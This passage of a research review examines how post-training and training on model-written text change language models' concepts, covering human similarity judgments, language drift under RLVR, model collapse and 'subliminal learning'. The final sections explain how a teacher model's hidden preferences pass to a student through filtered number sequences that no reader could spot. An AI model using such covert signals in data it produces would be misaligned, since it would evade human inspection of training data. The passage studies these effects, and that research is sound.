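| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 0.10 | 0.46 | 66% | 79% |

The two scales are not directly comparable, and the words differed. Still, the Gemma base models already represented words in a fairly human-like way, although their answers did not show it. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights rose only from 81% to 82% in the same test of representations. The four OpenELM models are an extreme case, because even after instruction tuning they almost never gave a valid answer, yet their representations agreed with the majority 77–81% of the time.

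Qwen2.5 fits this explanation less well. Its representations improved by 13 percentage points, and those of Minitron, a model with 4 billion weights, improved from 59% to 78%. Linhardt and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning brought the representations of such models closer to human similarity judgments. But they gave the base models each word on its own and gave the instruction-tuned models the word inside a chat template. A word on its own is an unusual input for a language model, so some of the improvement may come from the surrounding text. Testing both versions with the same input would show how much.

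Instruction-tuned models still differed from people in some ways. Most people thought "surfboard" was closer in meaning to "pier" than to "toothbrush", presumably because surfboards and piers are both found by the sea. Every base and instruction-tuned model chose "toothbrush".

### The same average with less variation

A model's similarity judgments could match people's perfectly on average and still vary more or less than people's do. The *average structure* of a group's judgments is the average of its members' similarity matrices, and the *spread* is how much the members differ from one another. Post-training can reduce the spread without changing the average structure.

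Suppose four people rate three pairs of animals for similarity from 0 to 10. Two judge by shape and rate a dolphin and a shark as very similar. The other two judge by ancestry and rate the dolphin as more similar to a cow, since both are mammals. A base model and an assistant each rate the same pairs four times.

| Ratings | Dolphin–shark | Dolphin–cow | Shark–cow |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 9, 9, 3, 3 | 1, 1, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
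| Base model | 8, 8, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 6, 6 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Assistant | 6, 6, 6, 6 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average in all three cases | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The three average matrices are identical, so both models would get a perfect score for agreement with human judgments. But the standard deviation of the ratings for dolphin and shark is 3 for the people, 2 for the base model and 0 for the assistant. The assistant gives the same ratings every time, and no person in the group gave those ratings.

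A measure like the one for Psych-201 would detect the difference. Suppose two of the people say a dolphin is more like a shark and two say it is more like a cow. A base model that gives each answer a probability of 50% scores 0.69, while an assistant that gives "shark" a probability of 95% scores 1.52, which is much worse.

Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, tested whether preference training reduces this kind of variation. They compared five pairs of models with 7 billion weights. They simulated different individuals by giving a model different contexts, such as an invented person's age, home town and job, or by increasing the randomness of its output.

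In one experiment, people had twice picked the colour they most associated with each of 199 words, and each of 150 simulated individuals did the same by giving hex codes. For each word, the researchers measured how far apart one individual's two answers were in CIELAB space (internal variability) and how far apart the answers of different individuals were (population variability). Their measure of diversity was

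d = |internal − population| / √2

averaged over individuals. If everyone has the same vague idea of the colour of "optimism", two answers from one person will differ about as much as answers from two people, and d will be close to zero. It will be high if each person has a definite idea but the ideas differ. The human average was 15.82, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 units between the two kinds of variability. No model came close to it, and models with preference training scored about 0.5 lower than those without. That is a small drop compared with the human figure, so preference training is probably not the main reason for the models' low diversity.

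The other experiment asked questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. A statistical method grouped individuals with similar answers and estimated the probability that a population had more than one concept of each animal or politician. For people, the probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for American politicians. Preference training lowered the probability for models by about 0.08 on average, and only a few of the models without such training reached the human level. Unlike people, the models did not show more variety for politicians than for animals.

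The simulated individuals often disagreed, at least as much as people do, but they rarely fell into groups with distinct concepts. Making the output more random did little to change this. Randomness spreads the answers out but doesn't add the structured differences found among people.

Murthy and colleagues' results apply to preference training in particular, because nearly all their comparison models had already been instruction-tuned. The only true base model, Llama 2, gave so many invalid answers that the researchers left it out of both analyses, which is further evidence that prompting can fail to reveal what base models know. In four of the five pairs, the preferences came from other AI models rather than people.

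They did not measure whether the average structure stayed the same, so their study shows only half of the pattern in the example. Linhardt and colleagues came closer to measuring both halves. They counted how often models agreed with the majority, and also checked whether a model's representations favoured one word more clearly when people agreed more. That correlation was below 0.4 even for models that matched the majority as often as a typical person does, and it was similarly weak for base models. Part of the difficulty in representing human disagreement therefore exists before post-training.

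## Reinforcement learning for correct answers: whether words and categories drift

In instruction tuning and preference training, people, or models that imitate them, still have some influence over how a reply is worded. Reinforcement learning with verifiable reward (RLVR) removes that influence from the reasoning text because it scores only the final answer. In Binz and colleagues' study, models trained for step-by-step reasoning fell further behind their base models at predicting human behavior than other post-trained models did, although they had usually gone through other kinds of post-training too. AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, learned some concepts that grandmasters lacked. A language model, by contrast, starts from human text, so RLVR might leave its words and categories unchanged or gradually change them.

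### Rewarding the answer and not the wording

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. The developers applied RLVR directly to a base model, without instruction tuning, because they thought human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover. They rewarded it for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer between the right markers. The content of the reasoning did not affect the reward.

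For each question, the model generated 16 responses, and training compared each one with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose that four of the 16 responses are correct and all have the right format. Counting 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43. Each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training makes a response with a positive advantage more probable as a whole, so if a correct response calls a rectangle a "square" but still gets the right area, training strengthens that usage together with the useful steps.

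A usage that makes correct answers even slightly more likely will tend to spread. If a usage doesn't affect the answer, it will appear in both correct and wrong responses, so its gains and losses should roughly cancel over many questions. The main restraint on wording was a small penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. But the developers replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the penalty slowed changes without tying the model to its original language.

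The model's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning also became hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the two main languages of the base model's training text. For the next version, DeepSeek-R1, the developers first trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning. They then added a reward equal to the share of words in the model's reasoning that were in the intended language. The reasoning became more readable, but performance fell slightly.

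That small loss may mean that mixing languages was useful, or just that a second goal competed with accuracy. Either way, mixing is weak evidence that the model's concepts changed. Bilingual people often switch languages mid-sentence, and a model that writes the Chinese word for "triangle" may still group triangles as it did before.

### Private agreements between networks

Researchers studied language drift before reasoning models existed. In *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020) trained pairs of small networks to play a game with cartoon scenes. A speaker network described one of two scenes, and a listener network had to pick that scene from the description. Both received a reward if the listener chose correctly. Most of the speakers had first learned to write captions from human examples.

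The researchers then replaced the listener with people. The table shows how often each kind of listener chose correctly when the two scenes were similar. Guessing would give 50%.

| Speaker's training | Listener trained with the speaker | Human listeners |
|---|---|---|
| reward only, no human language | 98% | 50% |
| human captions only | 77% | 78% |
| human captions, then reward | 82% | 62% |
| human captions and reward together | 94% | 71% |
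| reward for choosing among captions written by people | 96% | 88% |

Reward training improved communication between the networks, but often made the speaker's descriptions harder for people to understand. Sometimes the grammar collapsed, as when one speaker kept repeating the word "camping". Sometimes a word came to refer to something else, as when one speaker used "tree" for the ground and described a tent as being in the tree.

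The speaker in the last row could do neither of these things, because it could only choose from captions that people had written for the scene. For one scene it chose "Mike has a hat", although Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener picked the right one. The two networks must have attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat. So even when a network's sentences are fluent and true, it may not use them as people do.

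Results were mixed when the listener had learned from human captions and did not change during the game, a setup that might be expected to prevent such agreements. Human listeners' accuracy rose from 69% to 75% for a speaker trained with captions and then reward, with a penalty for changing its language. Accuracy fell slightly, from 71% to 68%, for the speaker trained on captions and reward together.

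A reasoning model is in some ways both speaker and listener, because it writes the reasoning and then uses it to produce the answer. Training adjusts both abilities at once, so the model could in principle develop its own private way of using words without anyone else involved.

### Three theorems about drift

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, asked whether the reward for correct answers is enough to allow this. They define language drift by comparing two sets of probabilities. For a prompt x, P(z, y | x) is the probability that human language would continue with the reasoning z and the answer y, and π(z, y | x) is the model's probability for the same text. The drift is

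LD(π) = average over x of Σ P(z, y | x) · ln( P(z, y | x) / π(z, y | x) )

This is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence, of the model from human language, measured in units called nats. It is zero if the probabilities are identical, and it becomes large if the model almost never produces something that people often write. Nobody can calculate it, because nobody knows the probability of every possible human text. Sullivan and Koller only need to assume that these probabilities exist.

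They prove that RLVR sets no upper limit on drift. The proof uses a hypothetical model that always gives the best answer, but first writes the reasoning text that people would be least likely to write. Blending more and more of this model into the starting model never lowers the reward, while the drift grows without limit.

They also prove that training on written solutions does limit how far a model can drift. A model that gave almost no probability to ordinary human text would fit the solutions worse than it did at the start, which this kind of training rules out. The limit depends on the starting model and the solutions, and it could be very high. The proof also assumes that the source of the solutions gives every possible text some probability. A real dataset is finite, so it constrains a model less than the theorem suggests.

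In the remaining theorem, Sullivan and Koller show that raising any limit on drift would allow a higher expected reward. They conclude that developers cannot restrict drift during RLVR without also restricting how well the model can perform.

The proof that drift has no limit treats any series of models as possible as long as the reward never falls, even if training is unlikely to produce it. Real training proceeds in small steps from an existing model, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting point. They therefore propose that drift happens mainly when a task is new to the model. When the base model can already solve the problems some of the time, training only has to make its good solutions more frequent. Otherwise the model has to find a new way to solve them, and it may start using language in new ways as a result.

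### Drift without any change in meaning

The definition covers the answer as well as the reasoning, so drift also rises when a model stops making human mistakes. Suppose that people answer a type of question correctly 60% of the time, and that a model answers correctly with probability q. Suppose also that the model's reasoning is indistinguishable from that of people who reach the same answer. The drift is then

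0.6 · ln(0.6 / q) + 0.4 · ln(0.4 / (1 − q))

| Model's accuracy | Drift in nats |
|---|---|
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 |
| 99% | 1.2 |
| 99.99% | 3.0 |

As accuracy approaches 100%, the drift approaches infinity, even though no word has changed its meaning. The model writes the same correct solutions that people write, only more often. This alone produces the theorem's conflict between reward and drift, so the theorem does not show that better performance requires stranger language.

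The measure can also stay low when the language is very strange. If a model writes like people half the time and produces gibberish the other half, every human text is half as probable as it would be if the model always wrote like people. The drift is therefore ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, which is less than the drift of a model that writes plain English and is right 99% of the time.

Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their last theorem can come entirely from the answers, but argue that it still counts as language drift. They point out that if a model kept the usual human reasoning on a task that people usually get wrong, but still answered correctly, it would be attaching right answers to wrong reasoning. The reasoning would have to mean something different from what it means to people. This is true if the model writes each piece of reasoning as often as people do, but it can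 also write the correct reasoning more often, as a student does after learning the method. Even for a problem that nobody has solved, the solution may be a new combination of familiar words, as most new mathematical proofs are.

### An experiment with school arithmetic

Sullivan and Koller also looked for drift in practice, using GSM8K, a collection of arithmetic word problems. They trained base versions of Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5 (1 to 1.5 billion weights each) with RLVR and, separately, on written solutions. They repeated both kinds of training from five random starting points, making 30 runs in all.

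Since they could not calculate the drift, they measured how well other models could follow the reasoning. They cut each reasoning text at ten points, from the beginning to nine tenths of the way through. Three small instruction-tuned models were given each fragment without the question and predicted the answer of the model that wrote it. A prediction counted as correct if it matched that model's answer, even if the answer was wrong. In a second test, the other four runs of the same model with the same kind of training made the predictions.

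The table shows accuracy on the problems and the difference in legibility between the two kinds of training, summed over all fragments. A negative difference means reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after training on written solutions. Accuracy before training counts a problem as solved if either the first or the last answer was right, because the base models often went on to make up more questions after answering.

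| Model | Right before training | Right after RLVR | Right after written solutions | Difference, outside readers | Difference, other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma 3 | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 | 61% | 79% | 63% | 0.02 | 0.56 |

Qwen could already solve most of the problems. The reward counted only its last answer, so about two thirds of its gain came from learning to stop after answering. Its reasoning was as legible after RLVR as after training on written solutions. The task was largely new to Llama and Gemma, and their reasoning was less legible after RLVR, both to outside readers and to other runs of the same model. The pattern held when the researchers compared versions with similar accuracy. They conclude that drift arises on new tasks and that each run drifts in its own direction.

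These results fit the hypothesis but don't isolate the cause. The task was familiar to only one of the three models, and that model also differed from the others in size and original training. A better test would give the same model both familiar and unfamiliar tasks.

The published comparison also omits the legibility of the base model's own reasoning, which is needed to measure how much RLVR changed the language. Training on written solutions teaches a model to write like them, which probably makes its reasoning easier to follow than before. A gap in legibility between the two kinds of training could therefore appear even if RLVR had not changed the language at all. The comparison between runs has the same weakness, because five runs trained on the same solutions will share a style, while five RLVR runs have no common text to copy.

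Some of the reasoning texts do use words oddly. In one problem, a man adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100 and offers a 30% discount. After RLVR, Llama called the $100 the total cost of the dog, reduced it to $70, and then correctly gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. In another problem, Llama gave 240 as the total number of sheep in three cities after adding up only two of the cities, then added the 20 from the third and got the right total. A reader whose fragment ended at 240 would naturally have guessed 240.

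Sullivan and Koller interpret the dog example as a change in what the phrase refers to. The phrase might instead be a loose description, or a mistake that happened not to affect the answer. The models trained on written solutions made similar mistakes. For example, one of the Gemma models wrote that 10 − 15 = 5 and that 15 − 15 = 5 in a problem about a traffic jam. Showing that "the cost of the dog" had acquired a new meaning would require evidence that the model uses it the same way across many problems, including some that also mention what the dog itself cost.

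The researchers checked whether the models' answers depended on their reasoning. When they replaced a model's reasoning with a text of similar length about a different problem, the probability of its original answer fell in every run, usually by a lot. So the models were using the words, but this check does not show whether they used them in the ordinary sense.

### Colour words after a reference game

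Research on colour comes closer to testing whether categories change. In *NeLLCom-Lex*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2025) trained very small networks on about 12,400 examples from a game in which people named one of three colours so that a partner could identify it. The networks received colours as CIELAB coordinates and learned to produce a single English word. A speaker network and a listener network then played the same game, with rewards based on how well the listener identified the colour.

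The researchers calculated a typical colour for each word by averaging the positions of all the colours a network gave that name. They did the same for people and measured the distance between the two averages. For networks that were given all three colours, the average distance was 20 units after learning from people and 47 after the game, a large shift given that black and white are only 100 units apart. One network that had called a colour "olive" now called it "purple", and another now called it "gray". A person had called it "sage". Both networks had called another colour "brown", but after the game one called it "teal" and the other called it "concrete".

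Not every change made the networks less human-like. After the game, they used more colour words and, like people, still chose more specific words when the three colours were similar. The range of a word also depended on what the game required. "Pink" covered a much wider region after games with three very different colours than after games with similar colours. Human words can also become broader or narrower as people's needs change.

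In a follow-up, *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) examined the shapes of the categories using the convexity score described earlier, which is lower for more scattered categories. They also tried two ways of making the categories more human-like. One was to have each speaker play with 5 or 30 listeners in turn instead of one. The other was to repeat the examples of rare colour words in the human data until each word had 100 or 200 examples.

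| Training | Words used | Convexity | Distance from human typical colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| human naming only | 14 | 0.60 | 10 |
| then 1 listener | 32 | 0.24 | 40 |
| then 30 listeners | 22 | 0.31 | 49 |
| 100 examples of rare words, then 30 listeners | 30 | 0.37 | 38 |
| 200 examples of rare words, then 1 listener | 43 | 0.20 | 27 |
| people | 49 | 0.32 | – |

With a single listener, the game raised the rate of correct identification from 87% to 94%, but convexity fell from 0.60 to 0.24. People scored 0.32, so the networks started above the human level and ended below it. They probably scored so highly at first because they used only about 14 words, and broad categories are easier to keep in one piece. After the game, "green" covered scattered parts of colour space.

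The researchers attribute the scattered categories to private agreements, like the one about Mike's hat. If a speaker has only one partner, the two can agree to use "green" for a few unrelated colours as well. A new partner would not know this, so playing with many partners favours categories that are easier to guess. Consistent with this explanation, convexity rose with the number of listeners. The researchers judge the arrangement with 30 listeners and 100 examples of each rare word to be the most human-like overall.

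But it restored the shapes of the categories much better than their positions. Even in that arrangement, the typical colour for a word was 38 units from the human one. The distance was greater with 30 listeners and no repeated examples than with one listener, even though every listener had started with human colour words. Repeating rare words 200 times brought the typical colours closest to the human ones after the game, but the categories were then the least convex. So a network's categories can be compact and orderly even if it applies "green" to colours that people would call something else.

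These networks are a poor guide to how much a language model would change. They were trained on each colour word only a few hundred times on average, whereas a language model is trained on a vast number of sentences containing the common ones. Every message in the game was a colour word, so every reward affected colour naming directly. RLVR on mathematics and programming rarely rewards a choice between "teal" and "green", although it changes weights that the model also uses for colour. Still, the networks show that rewards for success can change the range of things covered by a word that a system first learned from people, even while the system gets better at its task.

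### Changed wording and changed concepts

A model can adopt strange wording without grouping anything differently. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. The sentence is easy to translate, and no category has changed. If a model used "tree" for the ground, the word would have a new meaning, but the model might still treat trees as similar to bushes and the ground as similar to sand. A model could also write perfect English and have a different similarity structure, because ordinary sentences seldom reveal whether the writer finds a penguin more like a robin or a seal. Legibility is therefore a poor measure of concepts, and researchers have to measure similarity before and after RLVR to find out whether concepts have changed.

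In *Do Reasoning Models Enhance Embedding Models?*, Chan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning texts to models with 0.5 to 4 billion weights and recorded the embedding of every token. They mainly compared a 1.5-billion-weight model before and after an unusually long period of RLVR. The overall arrangement of the embeddings stayed much the same. A simple classifier trained to recognise the topics of news stories from the earlier version's embeddings also worked well on the later version's.

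The researchers then compared each token's nearest neighbours in the two versions:

overlap = (neighbours in both lists) / (neighbours in either list)

Two lists of ten neighbours that share six contain 14 different tokens, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. The average overlap for lists of ten was 0.48, so a token typically kept six or seven of its ten nearest neighbours. RLVR had left the large-scale structure in place but changed some of a typical token's nearest neighbours. Chan and colleagues suggest that this local change brings related steps of reasoning together.

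Training on written solutions changed the embeddings far more. The same 1.5-billion-weight model was made by training a mathematical model on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, and the overlap between the versions before and after this training was only 0.07, or about one neighbour in ten. This does not contradict Sullivan and Koller's theorem, since a finite limit can be high and they measure the probability of text, not internal structure. But RLVR is not necessarily the stage of post-training that changes a model's similarities most.

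Chan and colleagues also further trained several pairs of models to produce similar embeddings for whole texts with related meanings. They tested the models on tasks that included grouping texts and judging their similarity. On the multilingual tests, models that had gone through RLVR scored within 0.2 points of their counterparts on a 100-point scale. If RLVR had scrambled the meanings of common words, the difference would probably have been larger, although the further training could have repaired some of the damage.

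These results don't show whether the models became more or less like people. The researchers compared the models only with each other, and the neighbours they studied were tokens in reasoning texts, not concepts such as robins and penguins. A model could keep most of its structure and still lose the fine distinctions that people make.

Studdiford and colleagues appear to have published the only comparison with human similarity judgments at this stage of training. They report a weaker effect from RLVR than from earlier post-training, but caution that they had too few model versions for a systematic analysis. They measured similarity only through the models' answers, so any change could partly reflect how the models responded to the question.

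No published study appears to have tested a dedicated reasoning model against human similarity judgments immediately before and after RLVR. Such a study could also test Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis on concepts by training one group of models on familiar problems and another on new ones. The hypothesis predicts a larger change in the models that had to learn something new.

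## Training on text written by models: lost categories and hidden signals

A language model can inherit from people only what is in its training text, and models now write part of that text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that until 2024 developers mostly improved models by making them larger and training them on more web text, but high-quality web text then became scarce. Many developers now have existing models rephrase web pages, and some, including the makers of Kimi and Grok, have built large collections of such text. Developers also use model-written text in post-training. Companies rarely publish what share of a leading model's training text came from other models.

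Rare human categories might disappear from text that has passed through several models. Such text might also carry traces of the model that wrote it that no person would notice but that could influence the next model trained on it.

### How rare cases disappear

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a chain of models, each on the output of the one before. They started with OPT-125m, a small model already trained on ordinary text, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. The model then generated the next 64 tokens for every 64-token passage, producing an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on this dataset, used it to generate another, and continued this way for nine generations.

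The researchers tested each model on real Wikipedia text, using *perplexity*, which is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual token. A perplexity of 34 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Perplexity was 20 to 28 points higher in the later generations, which learned only from model-written text. The increase was small when the researchers mixed a random 10% of the original data into every generation, although they also trained those models for longer.

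*Model collapse* is the deterioration of models trained on text written by earlier models. At first a model loses rare cases, and eventually its output has little variety and little resemblance to the original text. In experiments, later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some errors that it would almost never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, a ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

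Even a model that learns perfectly will lose rare cases, because it learns from a limited sample. Suppose that each generation learns from 100 colour words, and that one of them, or 1%, is "teal". A model that has learned these frequencies exactly writes the next 100 words. The probability that "teal" is not among them is

(1 − 0.01)^100 = 0.37

If "teal" is missing, the next model has no evidence that the word exists, so it can't bring the word back. Otherwise "teal" may occur once, twice or more often, and the next model learns the new frequency. Repeating the calculation for every possible count gives the probability that the word has gone:

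| Generations | Probability that "teal" has disappeared |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 5 | 73% |
| 10 | 84% |

Shumailov and colleagues show that such a chain always ends with only one case left. "Teal" therefore eventually disappears from 99% of chains, and in the other 1% it replaces every other colour word by chance.

If each generation of text contains 1,000 colour words, and ten of the original ones are "teal", the chance of losing the word is about 1 in 23,000 in the first generation and 18% by the tenth. The risk depends more on the number of examples than on their percentage. Real training sets contain trillions of tokens, so chance alone would not remove "teal", but it could remove distinctions that people write down only a few times. The way a model generates text can cause further losses. Shumailov and colleagues used a search for highly probable continuations, which removes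 unusual wording however large the dataset is.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) tested how much of the loss comes from chance, using a very simple model that predicts each word from the two before it. The chain began with 30,000 words and punctuation marks from Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Le counted how many of the rarer words remained in the training text after 12 generations, with different amounts of fresh text from the book added.

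| Fresh text in each generation | Rare words remaining | Predicted from chance alone | Perplexity multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 20% | 20% | 7.7 |
| 10% | 49% | 49% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 75% | 75% | 1.6 |
| 50% | 86% | 86% | 1.3 |
| all earlier text kept | 100% | – | 1.3 |

Chance explains almost all of these losses. A small amount of human text has a large effect because it can restore words that the chain has lost. The 10% condition kept 49% of the rare words, although the fresh human text in any one generation contained only 15% of them.

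In a similar experiment with OPT-125m and no fresh text, 59% of rare words remained after ten generations, more than the 33% expected by chance. Every generation started again from the original OPT-125m, and Le suggests that its weights restored words that had disappeared from the text. In the Darwin experiment, filtering reduced the number of rare words that survived. Only 2% remained when Le kept the samples that looked most plausible by comparison with human text, compared with 20% when Le kept a random half. Developers usually filter model-written text for quality, so a filter that favours typical writing could remove the cases most at risk of being lost.

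Larger models lose rare forms partly by making them regular, not only by chance. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, ran two models with 7 billion weights through ten generations and tracked 50 types of sentence construction. The rarest quarter kept 32% of its original diversity, compared with 88% for the most common quarter. Rhetorical questions disappeared earlier than simple statements. Rare irregular verbs also became regular. "Wringed" replaced "wrung" by the third generation, while the much more common "went" mostly survived. Sampling can remove "wrung", but the models produced "wringed" by applying the general pattern for verbs, much as learners in the chains with invented colour words made random categories more orderly. The researchers used a setting that excluded the least likely tokens at every step, which must have sped up the loss of rare forms.

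### Keeping the original text

In most of these chains, new text replaces the old, whereas on the web, model-written text joins the human text already there. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two by training language models with 9 to 125 million weights on short children's stories. The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story when each generation's stories replaced the earlier ones, but performed as well or better when the researchers kept the original stories and all later ones. The extra data does not fully explain this, because models trained on equally large datasets of only new stories still got worse, though more slowly.

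They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models, in which each generation adds some random error. If new data replaces old data, the test error after n generations grows in proportion to n. If the data accumulates, the i-th batch is only 1/i of the total, and its contribution to the squared error is about 1/i². The total is then proportional to at most

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

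After ten generations this is 1.55, compared with 10 if the data is replaced, and it never exceeds 1.65.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the language experiment, so it shows the benefit of keeping the original data, not of keeping human data in particular. An average error can also hide the loss of rare categories. In a parallel experiment with photographs of faces, models trained on accumulated data still produced varied faces but no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

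Later papers disagree about how much human text is needed to prevent collapse. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of model-generated data can cause it. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small, fixed shares of real data don't prevent it, but that enough human data does. According to *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025), accumulating data can still produce a worse model than training on real data alone. Part of the disagreement is over the meaning of "collapse". Guo and colleagues cite a count of eight definitions, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues use the word for errors that keep growing. If it also covers any loss compared with training on human text, accumulating data reduces collapse but doesn't always prevent it. In Le's experiment, keeping all earlier text preserved every rare word, but perplexity still rose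 by 30%.

Current practice is closer to mixing model-written text with human text than to replacing human text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), researchers at Meta trained more than 1,000 models on different combinations of web text and model-written text. With large amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same performance 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. The researchers found no deterioration from rephrased text, but they saw some of the patterns that theories of model collapse predict when the mixture included textbook-style text written by a model. The study covered a single round of training, so it doesn't show what would happen over many generations of models.

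Rephrasing helps preserve human categories, because a person chose what the original page was about and which distinctions it made. But the model chooses the new words. A model trained on GPT-4's descriptions, for example, might pick up GPT-4's overly broad use of "turquoise" even if no colour word disappeared. Assistants also vary less than people, so some human variety may already be missing from the first generation of their text. None of these experiments measured similarity judgments or category boundaries from one generation to the next, so the evidence for lost categories comes from words and constructions.

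### Preferences hidden in numbers

A model can also learn a trait from model-written text in which no reader could find it. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Researchers instruct a *teacher* model to love owls, for example, and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They discard any reply that refers to the trait. They then train a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the remaining numbers. Afterwards, the student names owls as its favourite animal more often than before.

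Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues repeated this in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), using a Qwen model and 100,000 number sequences per teacher. Before training, the student model named cats 8% of the time when asked which animal it loved. This rose to 42% after training on numbers from a teacher that loved cats, but also to 39% when the teacher hated them. The student seems to have picked up the topic of cats but not the teacher's attitude. Attitude mattered more for the colour crimson, which students named as their favourite 65% of the time if the teacher loved it and 3% if the teacher hated it.

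The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student start from the same base model. If the numbers were linked to cats in a way any reader could learn, such as by including more nines because cats have nine lives, a student with a different base model should be able to learn from them too.

### Why the starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues gave a mathematical argument for the effect, which Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, summarise and test. Each small training step goes in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Suppose that learning to love owls has moved the teacher one small step, d, from the shared starting point. Let g be a list of how strongly each weight affects the tendency to write the number 87. The teacher's tendency to write 87 has then changed by g · d. A student that learns to copy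 this change takes a step in proportion to (g · d)g. The overlap between its step and the teacher's is in proportion to

(g · d)g · d = (g · d)²

If the steps are small enough, copying the teacher's numbers either moves the student towards the teacher's preference or leaves the student's preference unchanged, because a square can't be negative.

For example, suppose a teacher model has only two weights. Its tendency to say "owl" is the sum of the two, and its tendency to write 87 equals the first. Training it to say "owl" more often raises both weights by 0.1, so its tendency to write 87 also rises by 0.1. A student with the same design that copies this increase raises its own first weight by 0.1, which raises its tendency to say "owl" by 0.1, although it has seen only numbers. In a different model, raising the first weight might make 87 less likely. That model would have to lower the weight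 to copy the teacher's numbers, and would then say "owl" less often.

The argument covers only one small step from a shared start, but real training takes many. Kitkana and Arora tested whether it still applies over many steps, using small networks that recognise handwritten digits. The teacher had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student started with the same weights and learned to copy only the three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with 10% for guessing. At a typical step, the direction that helped the student copy the extra outputs was almost unrelated to the one that would have helped it recognise digits, but the slight overlap was positive 78% of the time. When the researchers removed this overlap from every step, accuracy fell to 10%, although the student copied the extra outputs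 just as well.

### What carries the signal in language models

Blank and colleagues found that an instruction such as "You love cats" has much the same effect as adding one fixed vector to the teacher's internal activity. This vector makes the teacher more likely to mention cats and slightly changes which numbers it writes. A student that learns to imitate the numbers acquires a similar vector, which has a similar effect on its answers about animals. When the researchers removed the vector from the teacher's activity, almost none of the preference reached the student. Preferences for animals whose vectors did not change the model's stated favourite, such as raccoons and giraffes, generally did not transfer either. The vector also explains why the starting model matters, since two models can both represent cats but connect them to different numbers.

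These connections seem to be largely accidental. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The change in preference became 1.9 times as large for a Gemma model and 1.3 times as large for a Llama model. The noise should have weakened the signal if it depended on meaningful associations, such as the one between cats and nine lives.

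The effect is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found it only with *LoRA*, a method that needs less computation because it leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them. The effect was strongest for additions of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the general instructions at the start of each conversation. A Qwen student trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher named wolves 50% of the time with the same instructions as in training and 13% of the time without them, compared with 9% before training. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer when they trained all the weights of three models.

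But a student can fail to pick up a preference even if the numbers contain enough information to identify it. In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) searched for the instruction that would make the original model most likely to write a given set of numbers. In theory, no other instruction fits the numbers better than the one the teacher received. Their method found an instruction that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. For numbers from a cat-loving teacher, the instruction described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". The method could also identify the animal from data that had no effect on the student, and changing the student's training sometimes made the preference appear.

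The need for shared starting weights probably limits how far such signals spread. A model trained from scratch on rephrased web pages has different starting weights from the model that rephrased them, so the mathematical argument for transfer does not apply. The effect is more likely when a company trains one version of a model on text from another. However, Hu and colleagues cite evidence of transfer between different models when the teacher's prompts cover a wide range of topics.

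### A grouping that people don't share

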